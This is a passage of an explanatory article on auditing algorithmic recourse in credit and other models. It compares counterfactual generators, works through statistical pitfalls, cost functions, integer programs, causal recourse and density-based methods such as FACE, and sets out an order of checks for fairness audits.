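- MOC runs an evolutionary search, as CERTIFAI does. It balances several aims, including a short distance and closeness to the data. From its results, Cavus and Yardimci took the candidate nearest to the person.

They measured each recommendation's distance from the person's current values, the number of features it changes, and its margin, meaning how far the model's score ends up beyond the approval threshold. The gap for each measure M is

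gap = max(0, average M for the unprivileged group − average M for the privileged group)

Friedman tests compared the gaps by ranking the options within each dataset and checking whether the ranks differed more than chance would explain. The table gives the p-values, the probabilities of differences at least as large as those observed if the options were equivalent.

| Measure | Between model classes | Between generators |
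|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Number of changed features | 0.836 | 0.074 |
| Margin | 0.289 | 0.004 |

The class of model made no significant difference at the 0.05 level, but the choice of counterfactual generator significantly affected distance and margin. What-If increased the burden on unprivileged groups, while MOC brought the gaps in distance and number of changes close to zero in all five datasets.

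If a gap shrinks when only the generator changes, at least part of it came from the search. An auditor can run several generators and, for each person, keep the smallest valid and attainable change that any of them finds. No such change can be smaller than the true minimum, so the smallest one found is always the best estimate. For a linear model, a solver can compute the minimum exactly.

Cavus and Yardimci suggest that MOC does better because it doesn't depend on how many training cases lie near a person, so it doesn't penalise groups with few records. This is plausible but untested, because they did not count the cases near each group's recommendations. If they are right, the gap under What-If is misleading about the model's decision boundary but may be informative about the data. An auditor who sees a gap under What-If but none under MOC should still check how many approved members of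 the group the records contain.

### How far the benchmark's results hold

A p-value of 0.058 is weak support for the claim that model class doesn't matter. In the Taiwan data, the gap in the number of changed features was 0.78 under logistic regression and 0.15 under gradient boosting. Cavus and Yardimci attribute the difference to local features of the boundary, but five datasets are too few to show that such differences cancel out.

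The tests also seem to overstate the amount of evidence. A Friedman statistic cannot exceed the number of blocks times one less than the number of options. With five datasets as blocks and three generators as options, the limit is 10, yet the reported statistic for margin is 11.09. The researchers must have entered several results from each dataset as separate blocks. Results from the same dataset are related, so the true p-values are probably higher than the published ones.

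Every recommendation in the study was valid, so the study cannot measure how often recourse is missing. Cavus and Yardimci describe only the protected attribute as fixed, and a search that can change every other feature will nearly always find something. Kothari and colleagues had proved that more than a fifth of the people their models refused on HELOC had no attainable change that would reverse the decision. Some of the valid recommendations in the benchmark are therefore probably impossible to follow, and MOC's small gaps may be partly due to changes that nobody could make.

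The gap between two groups also depends on how large the recommended changes are overall. If one generator returns average distances of 0.10 and 0.20 for the two groups, and another returns 0.02 and 0.04, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.02, although one group still has to change twice as much as the other. It therefore helps to report the ratio as well as the difference.

### Noise in small groups

In the German data, the test set had 14 refused people in the unprivileged group and 22 in the privileged group. Other groups must also have been small, since 50 people per group in the four larger datasets would have produced 3,600 recommendations, more than the actual total of 3,357. Because three generators worked on each refusal, that total covers only 1,119 refusals.

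Setting negative gaps to zero makes this problem worse. Suppose two groups have exactly the same average cost in the population. In repeated samples, the measured difference would be positive half the time and negative half the time, and would average out at zero. With the negative half set to zero, the average becomes

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

where σ is the standard error of the difference, its typical size when only chance is at work. The noisier the data, the larger the apparent burden on the unprivileged group.

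If distances within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, then with 14 and 22 people σ is 0.017 and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.007. With 50 people in each group, the average gap from chance would be about 0.004. Cavus and Yardimci report an average distance gap of 0.0076 for their ordinary models. The 0.05 is invented, so this does not prove that their gap is noise, but a gap of that size needs a confidence interval before anyone interprets it as burden.

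Cutting off negative values also hides cases where the other group is worse off. On HELOC, people with short credit histories got favourable predictions about 1.7 times as often as people with long ones, so it isn't obvious which group the models disadvantaged.

An auditor can avoid both problems by keeping the sign of each gap and running a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among the refused people several thousand times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. If the shuffled gaps are often as large as the real one, the sample is too small to support a conclusion. The test takes a few lines of code and works with any generator.

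### Fairer predictions with wider gaps

Cavus and Yardimci also tested whether methods for making predictions fairer do the same for recourse. Reweighting gives some records more influence during training, to balance the outcomes of the two groups. Uniform resampling repeats records from under-represented groups. Preferential resampling duplicates or discards records near the decision boundary.

They call predictions fair if the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's rate lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Each method has 15 settings (five datasets times three model classes). The counts below come from their published ratios.

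| Training method | Fair rates of favourable predictions | Fair true positive rates | Average margin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.200 |
| Reweighting | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.234 |
| Uniform resampling | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0.270 |
| Preferential resampling | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.0925 |

Reweighting helped in some settings. For the logistic regression on HELOC, it moved the ratio of true positive rates from 1.331 to 1.000. But it raised the average distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and uniform resampling raised it to 0.0125. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting moves the boundary into regions with few cases from the unprivileged group, though they did not measure where it moved.

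Preferential resampling has the best result in the table, a margin gap less than half that of the ordinary models, but this improvement could easily be chance. The four methods differed significantly only in distance (p = 0.0016), not in margin (p = 0.580) or the number of changes (p = 0.706). Preferential resampling also made one kind of unfairness much worse in the census data. High-income women went from being slightly less likely than high-income men to get a correct prediction (a ratio of about 0.92) to being 1.61 to 1.77 times as likely.

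For an auditor, the results for reweighting mean that a gap in recourse may be a side effect of an earlier correction.

### Costs that nobody checked

All these gaps depend on a cost function, and researchers have rarely checked whether these functions match the effort people would have to make. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, found no serious earlier benchmark, computational or human. They devised four metrics to check whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance, and tested the functions by computation and against human judgement. Functions based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when large language models supplied extra judgements in place of people.

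The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into numbers. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, use it in AReS, their method for summarising the recommendations that a model's refused groups receive. They argue that even experts struggle to put a figure on how hard it is to raise one's income, but can easily say that it is harder than changing the number of one's bank accounts. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that someone judges feature i harder to change than feature j, the model assumes

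pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

and uses β as the cost. If 80% of experts say income is harder to change, its β is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Costs of 1.39 for income and 0 for bank accounts fit the experts' answers exactly as well as 2.39 and 1, but a new bank account has zero cost under the first pair and more than a third of the cost of a raise under the second. Researchers have to choose between such values by convention. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), for example, scales the costs so that they add up to 1. Ley and colleagues add that the model does not account for differences between people or links between costs. More labels from a language model would not solve this, since they would still describe how hard a change is for people in general.

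*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) also provides direct evidence that distance is a poor guide to how people respond. The study recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, told them to imagine that an AI system had refused them, and showed each five recommendations based on their own profile. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each recommendation was a reasonable explanation and whether they would act on it. Across 1,738 ratings, neither the number of changes nor their total size was related to acceptance. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as they grew, and then stayed flat.

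The distance did not reflect how hard some changes would be for people. Going from junior college to a university degree was a single change of size 0.40, and adding two hours of daily work was a single change of size 0.20. Few people would call the degree only twice as hard as the extra work, which one participant said they would do "in a heartbeat".

The result on acceptance is less damaging than it looks. Everybody in the experiment was refused because the loan was too large for their income, but the researchers left income out of the profiles, so participants who doubted that an extra two hours of teleworking explained their refusal were right. The result on willingness to act matters more for audits. If one group needs eight changes on average and another needs ten, members of both may be equally unlikely to try, and the gap is weak evidence of which group is worse off. However, willingness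 to act is not the same as difficulty, and nobody in the study had to carry out a recommendation.

People also differ in what they find hard. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) treats each person's cost function, which represents how hard different changes are for them, as unknown and samples many plausible ones. In a small test with 100 simulated users, human raters saw each user's situation and preferences and compared this method's recommendations with those from Ustun and colleagues' method. The raters preferred this method's recommendations for 57% of the users and Ustun and colleagues' for 25%. They judged 60% of this method's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the other's. Because the raters were role-playing, the test shows that stated preferences change which advice seems sensible, but it doesn't measure real effort.

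An auditor can apply the same idea to groups by finding the point where the ranking reverses. Suppose refused women mostly need to pay off £3,000 and refused men mostly need to stay in their jobs for two more years. If a year of waiting is as hard as paying off £1,000, the women's burden is higher (£3,000 against £2,000). If a year is as hard as paying off £2,000, the men's is higher (£4,000 against £3,000). The ranking reverses at £1,500 a year. Reporting that figure lets readers decide whether the finding depends on an unreasonable exchange rate between time and money.

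### Where refused people start

Even with a perfect generator and agreed costs, the group with the higher burden may not be the one the model is biased against. Ley and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that approves people only if they meet a first requirement and also have healthcare. The first requirement is harder for women. Meeting it from scratch costs them 3, while it costs men 2 (getting a job and property). Getting healthcare costs 1.

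The rule is clearly biased against women, yet most of the women it refuses need fewer changes to be accepted than most of the men it refuses. Of the refused women, 90% already meet the job and property requirement and lack only healthcare, so they need one change. Of the refused men, 90% have healthcare but lack the job and the property, so they need two.

If the remaining 10% of each group need the opposite change, the burden is 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men. Under the men's rule, the women's burden would be 1.1. The biased rule therefore adds 0.1 to the women's burden, but their better starting points lower it by 0.8, which hides the bias completely.

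Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, propose judging fairness between groups by burden. By that measure this model is unfair to men, and in a sense it is, since they have more to do. But an auditor would be wrong to infer that the model's rule is stricter for men.

Ley and colleagues then tested whether practitioners would notice. They recruited 24 people with a background in AI and showed half of them explanations from AReS and the other half explanations from their own method, GLOBE-CE. After they removed people who had misunderstood the concepts and made the groups equal in size, eight remained in each. In both groups, seven of the eight said that the recommendations were biased. None of the AReS users described the bias correctly, while all seven of the GLOBE-CE users did. Ley and colleagues attribute the difference to GLOBE-CE showing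 how many people each rule applied to.

A second model had a gap in recourse cost related to whether people were foreign workers, and was simple enough that the true minimum costs could be calculated. AReS returned changes with higher recourse costs than necessary. One of its eight users saw a bias and none described it correctly, while five GLOBE-CE users saw a bias and four described it correctly. The study is tiny and its researchers were testing their own method, but the result for the first model can be checked with arithmetic, without a user study.

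Real models show the same mixture of causes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes differences in burden in credit and recidivism prediction to how learned boundaries interact with differences between the groups, not to intentional discrimination. People's starting points can still be unjust. If employers had turned the men in the example away because of their sex, the men's higher burden would reflect discrimination by the employers rather than by the model.

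An auditor can separate the effect of the model's rule from that of people's starting points by comparing people who start from the same place. Under this model, a man and a woman who both have healthcare but neither a job nor property would need changes of size 2 and 3, respectively, a bias that the averages did not show. Exact matches are rare in real data, so the auditor may instead have to switch the protected attribute in each record and look for proxies, as Goethals and colleagues did.

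### Equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose one model approves anyone with savings of at least £4,500, and another approves anyone with debts of £6,000 or less. People with savings tend to have small debts, so both rules might predict repayment equally well. The applicant with £2,000 in savings and £9,000 in debts would have to save another £2,500 to be approved by the first model, or pay off £3,000 of debt to be approved by the second. If the bank switched models after she had saved the money, it would refuse her again.

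The choice of model can also determine which group is worse off. If refused women tend to have small savings and refused men tend to have large debts, women face the higher burden under the savings model and men face it under the debt model. Neither gap follows from the data alone. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that applicants may have grounds to question a refusal when an equally accurate model would have granted the loan, and that such conflicts between models complicate recourse.

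To be safe against a change of model, a person needs a recommendation that works under both models. For the applicant above, that means saving £2,500 and paying off £3,000. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* derives an upper limit on the average size of the change such recommendations require. The limit rises with the difference between the two models' scores for people whom either model refuses. It does not depend directly on the models' overall error rates, so similar accuracy does not guarantee similar recourse. In the paper's experiments, recommendations supported by real data were more likely to remain valid under a different model than those that asked for the smallest possible change.

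Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of model matters. He trained 24 linear models with similar accuracy on the German credit data, selected people whom at least half the models refused, and limited each person's total change to 2 standard deviations. On average, 92.5% of these people had a successful change within this limit under any one model. But only 64.4% had one under every model, so more than a third had none under at least one model. Only 57.2% had a successful change that was the same for all the models. With a limit of 5, Jabbari's algorithm found such a change for 99.7%.

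The differences between groups were also unstable. In the Give Me Some Credit data, the gap in success rates between people under 40 and people aged 40 or over fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points when the budget rose from 5 to 10. In the COMPAS data, the gap between women and men rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. These figures are for changes that satisfy all 24 models, where the gaps were generally larger than for single models. Jabbari warns that the confidence intervals are often wide. He also trained some of his models on random subsets of the features, which probably makes them disagree more than the models a bank would seriously consider.

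To check for this, an auditor can train a few dozen models of similar accuracy on the same records and compute the gap for each. If women have the higher burden under nearly all of them, the cause probably lies in the data or the features. If the direction of the gap varies, the cause is the bank's choice of model. That choice still affects the people refused, and a bank that knows of an equally accurate model with a smaller gap would need a good reason not to use it.

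### An order for the checks

The checks work best in a fixed order, because each relies on the results of earlier ones and the last takes the most work. The steps below use a made-up audit in which a bank has refused 300 women and 300 men, and its generator reports average costs of 3.0 for the women and 2.0 for the men.

1. **Verify.** For each refused person, the auditor establishes whether any attainable change exists, counts the fixed predictions in each group, and leaves those people out of the averages. If one group has clearly more of them, the auditor looks for the feature that blocks them. In the example, 24 women and 21 men have fixed predictions, a difference that chance could easily produce.
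2. **Change the generator.** The auditor runs generators of different designs on everyone else and keeps the cheapest attainable change for each person. The averages fall to 2.4 and 1.9, so half of the original gap came from the search.
3. **Vary the costs and constraints.** The auditor recalculates the gap with several plausible cost functions, and again with any disputed constraint removed, such as a rule that the size of the loan cannot change. Here the gap varies between 0.2 and 0.8 but always goes against women. Had it changed direction, the auditor would have had to report that the result depends on the assumptions.
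4. **Compare similar people.** Among women and men with the same finances, the gap is 0.3. The remaining 0.2 comes from where the two groups start. If nothing had remained among similar people, the auditor would have no evidence of a stricter rule for women.
5. **Retrain.** The auditor first trains 20 equally accurate models on the same records, and 18 of them show a gap against women. The bank then collects 500 new records of women, including some it would have refused, and 500 of men. With the women's records added, the gap among similar people falls to 0.05, and with the men's records it stays at 0.29. Most of what was left of the gap therefore came from missing data on women.

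Every gap, however small, needs a permutation test or a confidence interval. A small gap is weaker evidence of fairness if the bank knew about the audit in advance, because a model can be made to look even-handed in this kind of audit.

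## How can recommendations be limited to changes a person can make?

Some of the misleading gaps between groups come from generators that recommend changes nobody could make. A generator can handle a constraint such as "age never falls" in three ways. It can search only among permitted changes, search freely and then discard results that break the constraint, or add a penalty for each violation to the distance it minimises.

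Penalties are easy to add to an existing search, but they provide the weakest guarantee that a recommendation will be achievable. Suppose the generator picks the change with the lowest score. For the 58-year-old applicant, the best permitted change scores 14, while being 48 scores 1 plus a penalty of 12 for changing age. The generator selects the impossible change because its total is only 13. A penalty of 20 would correct her recommendation, but the generator would still recommend being younger to someone whose best permitted change scored 30.

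Filtering leaves only permitted changes. An empty result doesn't prove that no permitted change exists, because the generator may not have produced one. If one random candidate in 10,000 would pass the filter, a batch of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none that pass.

If the constraints are built into the search, every recommendation satisfies them. If the search is also exhaustive, an empty result proves that no permitted change would alter the model's decision.

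The generator by Sabu and colleagues uses all three. It draws random candidates from a model of people with good outcomes. It removes forbidden values, such as a lower age, before drawing, and then discards candidates that break causal rules or that the deciding model would reject. Large changes make a candidate less likely but don't rule it out. On the census data, 18.5% of the draws passed the filter, and everyone got at least one permitted recommendation within 10,000 draws. They warn that stricter constraints could leave too few candidates.

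### The cheapest permitted action

Ustun and colleagues build the constraints in by writing the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. As a made-up example, suppose a bank scores the 58-year-old applicant with a simple formula, with money in thousands of pounds:

score = 37 + income + 4 · savings − 2 · debt − 3 · credit cards − age

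She earns £30,000, has £2,000 in savings, owes £9,000 and holds three cards. Her score is −10, and the bank approves anyone with 0 or more. Her age and income are fixed, and the table lists the permitted changes.

| Feature | Permitted change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Add £1,000 | 4 | 6 |
| Savings | Add £2,500 | 10 | 16 |
| Debt | Pay off £3,000 | 6 | 9 |
| Debt | Pay off £5,000 | 10 | 17 |
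| Credit cards | Close one | 3 | 3 |
| Credit cards | Close two | 6 | 8 |

The program is

minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ

subject to, for every feature j that can change,

- Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ ≥ 10
- aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ
- uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1
- uⱼ and every vⱼₖ are 0 or 1

Here aⱼ is the change in feature j, wⱼ is the number of points per unit, and cⱼₖ is the cost of option k for that feature. The switch vⱼₖ is 1 if she takes that option, and uⱼ is 1 if she leaves the feature alone. The first constraint requires a gain of at least 10 points. The second sets each change to the selected option. The third allows only one option per feature, so she cannot select both "close one card" and "close two cards".

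With three choices for each feature, including no change, there are 27 combinations. The lowest-cost combination that gains 10 points is to save £1,000 and close two cards, at a cost of 14. A solver can prove this without trying all 27. It first lets the switches take fractional values. The minimum cost is then 13.5, which she reaches by saving £1,000, closing one card and taking half of the £3,000 option for debt. No permitted action can cost less than 13.5, and all the costs are whole numbers, so 14 is the minimum. In larger problems, the solver sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, repeats the calculation for each case, and drops any case that cannot beat the best action found so far.

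She could pay off £1,500, half the amount in the debt option. The program leaves out this smaller repayment only because the table doesn't list it. Ustun and colleagues note that listing options in small enough steps avoids the problem.

To give her a choice, they forbid the combination of features just used and solve the program again. Her next recommendations would be to save £1,000 and pay off £3,000 of debt (cost 15), or to save £2,500 (cost 16). After six combinations, the solver would prove there are no others.

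The method is exact for linear models. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest a linear approximation around the person's current values. The approximation may find useful actions, but it can no longer prove that none exist.

### Several recommendations at once

DiCE takes a different approach to choice. Its developers, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for k recommendations c₁, …, cₖ together:

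minimise (1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The first term penalises recommendations that the model would refuse, and the second penalises distance from the person's current values x. The determinant det(K) rewards variety among the recommendations. For two recommendations a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when d = 1.

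The original version of DiCE starts from random points and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all k points in the direction that lowers the total fastest. It therefore needs a model with a smooth score, such as a neural network, although a later variant uses a genetic search instead. At the end, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the decision stays favourable.

Users can set a range for each feature or list the features that may change. But the search cannot enforce a rule that links features, such as "a new degree takes time, so age must rise too". Mothilal and colleagues checked the recommendations for the census data against this rule and the rule that education cannot fall. Of the recommendations that changed someone's education, more than a third broke one of the rules. For people who already had higher degrees, the share was almost half. Mothilal and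 colleagues suggest filtering out such recommendations, but say building the rules into the search would be more efficient.

Sabu and colleagues compared DiCE with an integer-programming method and their own generator. The table shows how often the recommendations kept fixed features the same and changed others only in permitted directions, and how many people got at least one recommendation that met every requirement.

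| Method | Census: advice that obeys | Census: people served | German credit: advice that obeys | German credit: people served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 43.1% | 59.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Integer programming | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Sabu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DiCE's 0.4% rate is surprising because DiCE can hold features fixed. The way the benchmark configured DiCE may partly explain the result. The 100% rates for the other two methods follow from their design.

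### When one change brings about another

All these searches treat a recommendation as a list of separate changes. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) instead treat an action as an intervention, where a person changes one feature and the features that depend on it change as a result.

In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If salary and balance were independent, she would need a raise of $25,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The effect of a $10,000 raise takes three steps to calculate:

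1. Infer what else affects her balance: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the lender approves her. Treating the features as independent overstated the raise she needs by a factor of 2.5. She would still have to wait until she had saved the extra $3,000.

Ignoring such links can also hide a gap between groups. If people in another group could save only 10% of a raise, they would need a raise of about $16,700 instead of $10,000, but an audit that treats the features as independent would report $25,000 for both groups.

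Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on 50 refused applicants from the German credit data. Recommendations that ignored causal links required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on causal equations that the researchers estimated from the data.

Advice that ignores how one change affects another can also understate what a person must do, and may even be unattainable. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she seems to need 0.5 more income. But if her spending rises by a fraction α of any raise, she needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. With α = 0.5 she needs twice as much as it seemed, and if she spends the whole raise, no raise is enough.

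Causal models also allow for features that a person can change only indirectly. Karimi and colleagues distinguish these features, such as a credit score, from those that cannot change at all, such as race. Paying off a debt may improve a credit score, so a search that keeps the score constant would miss this route to approval.

### Uncertain causes

In practice, nobody knows exactly how one feature affects another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, without this knowledge, there is no general guarantee that a recommended change will succeed when the changed features affect others. The proof uses two causal models that predict different results for the same person after the same action. Because the models agree on every observation and every possible experiment, more data cannot show which is right.

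Two proposed methods can be used when a recommendation can't be guaranteed to work, but both assume that the analyst knows which features affect which others. One averages the predicted score over many possible equations for these effects and requires that average to clear the threshold by a margin, which is larger when the predictions vary more. The other estimates how an action would affect people similar to the applicant, which requires fewer assumptions but gives less personal advice.

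Often even the direction of an effect is unclear. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant. The data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the easiest change under each assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either assumption.

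The more causal diagrams a recommendation has to satisfy, the fewer people get one. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 20 features, 341 of 1,000 people received a recommendation that should work under every diagram consistent with the data, and it worked for 251 of them. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, 436 people received a recommendation, but it worked for only 184. The success rate fell from 74% to 42%, so most people who received a recommendation under the looser rule would have made the effort without success. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) instead assumes that the causal model is known and leaves uncertainty about it to future research.

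Plečko and colleagues add that people's circumstances change between attempts. A student who fails an exam, attends extra teaching and retakes it has the same ability but may have slept better or worse. The researchers develop one method that predicts the effect of an action from ordinary data, assuming that these circumstances stay stable in certain ways. They develop other methods for analysts who have records of the same people before and after they acted.

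### Records of how people change

Records that follow people over time can also show whether a recommended change ever happens. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, compare the recommended change, e − x, with the changes Dᵢ that real people went through between two dates:

L = average of the s smallest values of ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖

A low L means that at least s people changed in a similar way. Comparing a recommendation with changes people have made can catch problems that a comparison with individual cases would miss. For example, many people have a different job from the applicant, and many have been in their job longer, but nobody switches to a new job and gains years of service in it at the same time.

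One test of the measure used hospital records taken at admission and four hours later. A model predicted acute respiratory failure for 229 patients, and DiCE searched for ten recommendations per patient. When all 1,350 features could change, 74% of the recommendations were so far from any observed change that they probably altered a feature that had not changed for anyone. About half altered something fixed, such as religion or hospital ward. When only 20 features based on vital signs could change, every recommendation resembled an observed change, but DiCE found recommendations for only 120 patients.

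Asemota and Hooker also added L to the quantity that a generator minimises and tested this on the census data. With a target income of $50,000, the share of recommendations that changed a fixed feature fell from 84% to 0%. But the average share of each person's recommendations that reached the target also fell, from 93% to 53%, and the share of people with no recommendation that reached it rose from 2% to 22%. The census data don't follow people over time, so the researchers simulated how people change and kept fixed features constant in the simulation. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on real records.

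Even real records show only that a change happened, not whether the person chose it or could have brought it about. Asemota and Hooker call a change plausible if it respects the limits of reality and achievable if the particular person can make it. A change of career is plausible for most people, but someone's education, location or family may make it unachievable.

### Asking the person

The simplest way to find out what someone can do is to ask them, and an integer program can include the answer as a constraint. If the 58-year-old applicant needs all three of her cards, the lowest-cost action is to save £1,000 and pay off £3,000, with a cost of 15. Preferences change the costs. If she instead finds saving twice as hard as the table assumes, two actions tie for the lowest cost, at 17, and neither involves saving. She can pay off £5,000, or pay off £3,000 and close two cards.

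People may not know their limits until they see the alternatives. Mothilal and colleagues therefore expect users to look at a first set of recommendations, add constraints and search again. *GAM Coach* (2023) also aims to make recourse interactive and user-centred. But asking everyone takes time, and recent research such as Kenny and colleagues' evaluation of cost functions has partly relied on language models instead.

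Personalized recommendations can also be abused. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the risk to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A single refusal can have thousands of counterfactuals, so a lender can search for one that hides the role of age or race and present it as tailored to the applicant. Recording the constraints and costs before the search would make this abuse harder, because an auditor could then repeat the search.

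### Who decides what is possible?

Whoever writes the constraints decides which changes count as possible. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that these decisions often contain hidden assumptions about people's lives. Advising a teacher to become an engineer ignores discrimination and the cost of training. Another degree may be feasible for someone with money and free time but not for someone without them. Advising someone to cut non-essential spending may mean treating church donations or family gatherings as waste.

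Constraints based on an average person can hide the differences an audit is meant to find. Suppose a bank assumes that anyone can work ten more hours a week, and its model would approve everyone who did. An audit using that assumption would count every refused applicant as having recourse. If 40% of the disabled applicants and 5% of the others cannot work longer hours and have no other route to approval, the audit would miss all of them, as well as the gap of 35 percentage points between the groups. The same problem arises if the bank assumes that everybody can save £1,000, including people who spend their whole income on rent and food. Assuming that people can do too little is also harmful, because a bank that treated every disabled applicant as unable to work longer hours would withhold useful advice from the 60% who can.

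Kothari and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by auditing only with constraints that nobody contests, so disagreements about working hours or savings can't overturn a finding that someone has no recourse. But such an audit can only reveal harm, not show that a model is safe. If it finds that 20 of 100 refused people have no way to get approved, the true number is at least 20, because some of the other 80 may be unable to make the changes the audit treats as possible.

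The same limit applies to comparisons between groups. If the audit finds that 20% of refused people in each of two groups have no recourse, personal circumstances could raise the true figures to 25% in one group and 50% in the other. The auditor would have to ask people in both groups what they can change to detect that difference. A lender that gives advice also has to ask, because a change that nobody can prove impossible may still be out of reach for the applicant.

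## How can recommendations be kept close to real cases, and does this hide the warning?

A recommendation can satisfy every constraint and still describe a borrower unlike any real one, such as one with an income of £18,000 and debts of £70,000. To avoid this, many generators search only where many training cases lie close together. A common measure of this density is the kernel density estimate, which places a small bump over each training case and adds up the bumps. The total is high where there are many similar cases and close to zero where there are none.

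The argument for a density rule is that if many people have had nearly the recommended values, those values must be possible, and that the model had examples to learn from. But Asemota and Hooker warn that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest among the majority, and the rule may give ethnic minorities worse advice.

### FACE: a route through real cases

FACE, the method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, applies the density rule to the whole route as well as to its end point:

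1. It treats every training case as a point and links two points if the distance between them is below a chosen limit.
2. It removes links that stand for forbidden changes, such as a change of sex. An applicant can ask for more removals, for example of every link that involves a divorce.
3. It gives each remaining link a weight that rises with its length and falls with the density halfway along it.
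4. It marks as targets all cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
5. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the route to a target with the lowest total weight.

In their experiments, the weight of a link between cases xᵢ and xⱼ is

wᵢⱼ = −log p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where p̂ is the estimated density, on a scale from 0 to 1.

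This made-up example has an applicant, P, and four past customers, A, B, C and D. The model approves A and D and refuses B and C. B, C and D lie in a line from P at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and A lies 1.2 away on the other side. With a link limit of 1.5, there are four links.

| Link | Distance | Density halfway | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to A | 1.2 | 0.02 | 4.7 |
| P to B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
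| B to C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C to D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The nearest approved customer is A, but the path to A crosses a region with almost no data. The path to D is two and a half times as long, but its weight is only 1.7, so FACE recommends D.

Suppose the bank has no record of B. The distance from P to C is 2, which is over the limit, so there is no route to D. FACE recommends A or, if the data around A are too sparse for it to be a target, nothing. Raising the limit to 2 links P to C, but without B the density halfway between them may be only 0.1. The route to D then has a weight of 5.1, so FACE recommends A again. Removing a single record changed the advice, even though the loan model stayed the same.

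Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data. Strict settings produced no recommendation, looser settings produced a good one, and still looser settings produced a bad one. They describe starting with strict settings and loosening them until a recommendation appears. If a lender does this for each applicant, people with few similar cases will tend to need the loosest settings. The lender could then report that everyone received advice, even though some groups received worse advice.

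### Learning what favourable cases look like

FACE can recommend only profiles that somebody in the data has. Two methods from 2026 learn a probability model of favourable cases, which can also evaluate combinations that are not in the data. Both use a probabilistic circuit, a network that calculates a profile's probability from simple parts. Some of its nodes multiply the probabilities of separate features, and others average over alternative patterns, such as "older homeowner" and "young tenant". The circuit gives an exact probability for any combination of values.

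Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, look for the most probable favourable profile that the applicant may move to:

maximise log p⁺(x)  subject to f(x) = 1 and x ∈ F(x₀)

Here p⁺ is the circuit for favourable cases, f(x) = 1 means approval, and F(x₀) contains the permitted profiles for applicant x₀. Solving this separately for everyone would be slow, so they train a neural network to produce approximate answers:

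1. They divide numerical features into bands and fit one circuit to favourable cases and another to unfavourable ones.
2. They train the network on profiles drawn from the circuits. It receives the applicant's fixed features, the probability of her current profile under p⁺, and a summary of the nearest approved profiles. Its training penalises advice that the model would refuse, that changes many features, that is improbable among favourable cases, or that is typical of unfavourable ones. A mask gives forbidden values a probability of zero.
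3. A short local search then undoes unnecessary changes and tries to repair advice that the model would still refuse.

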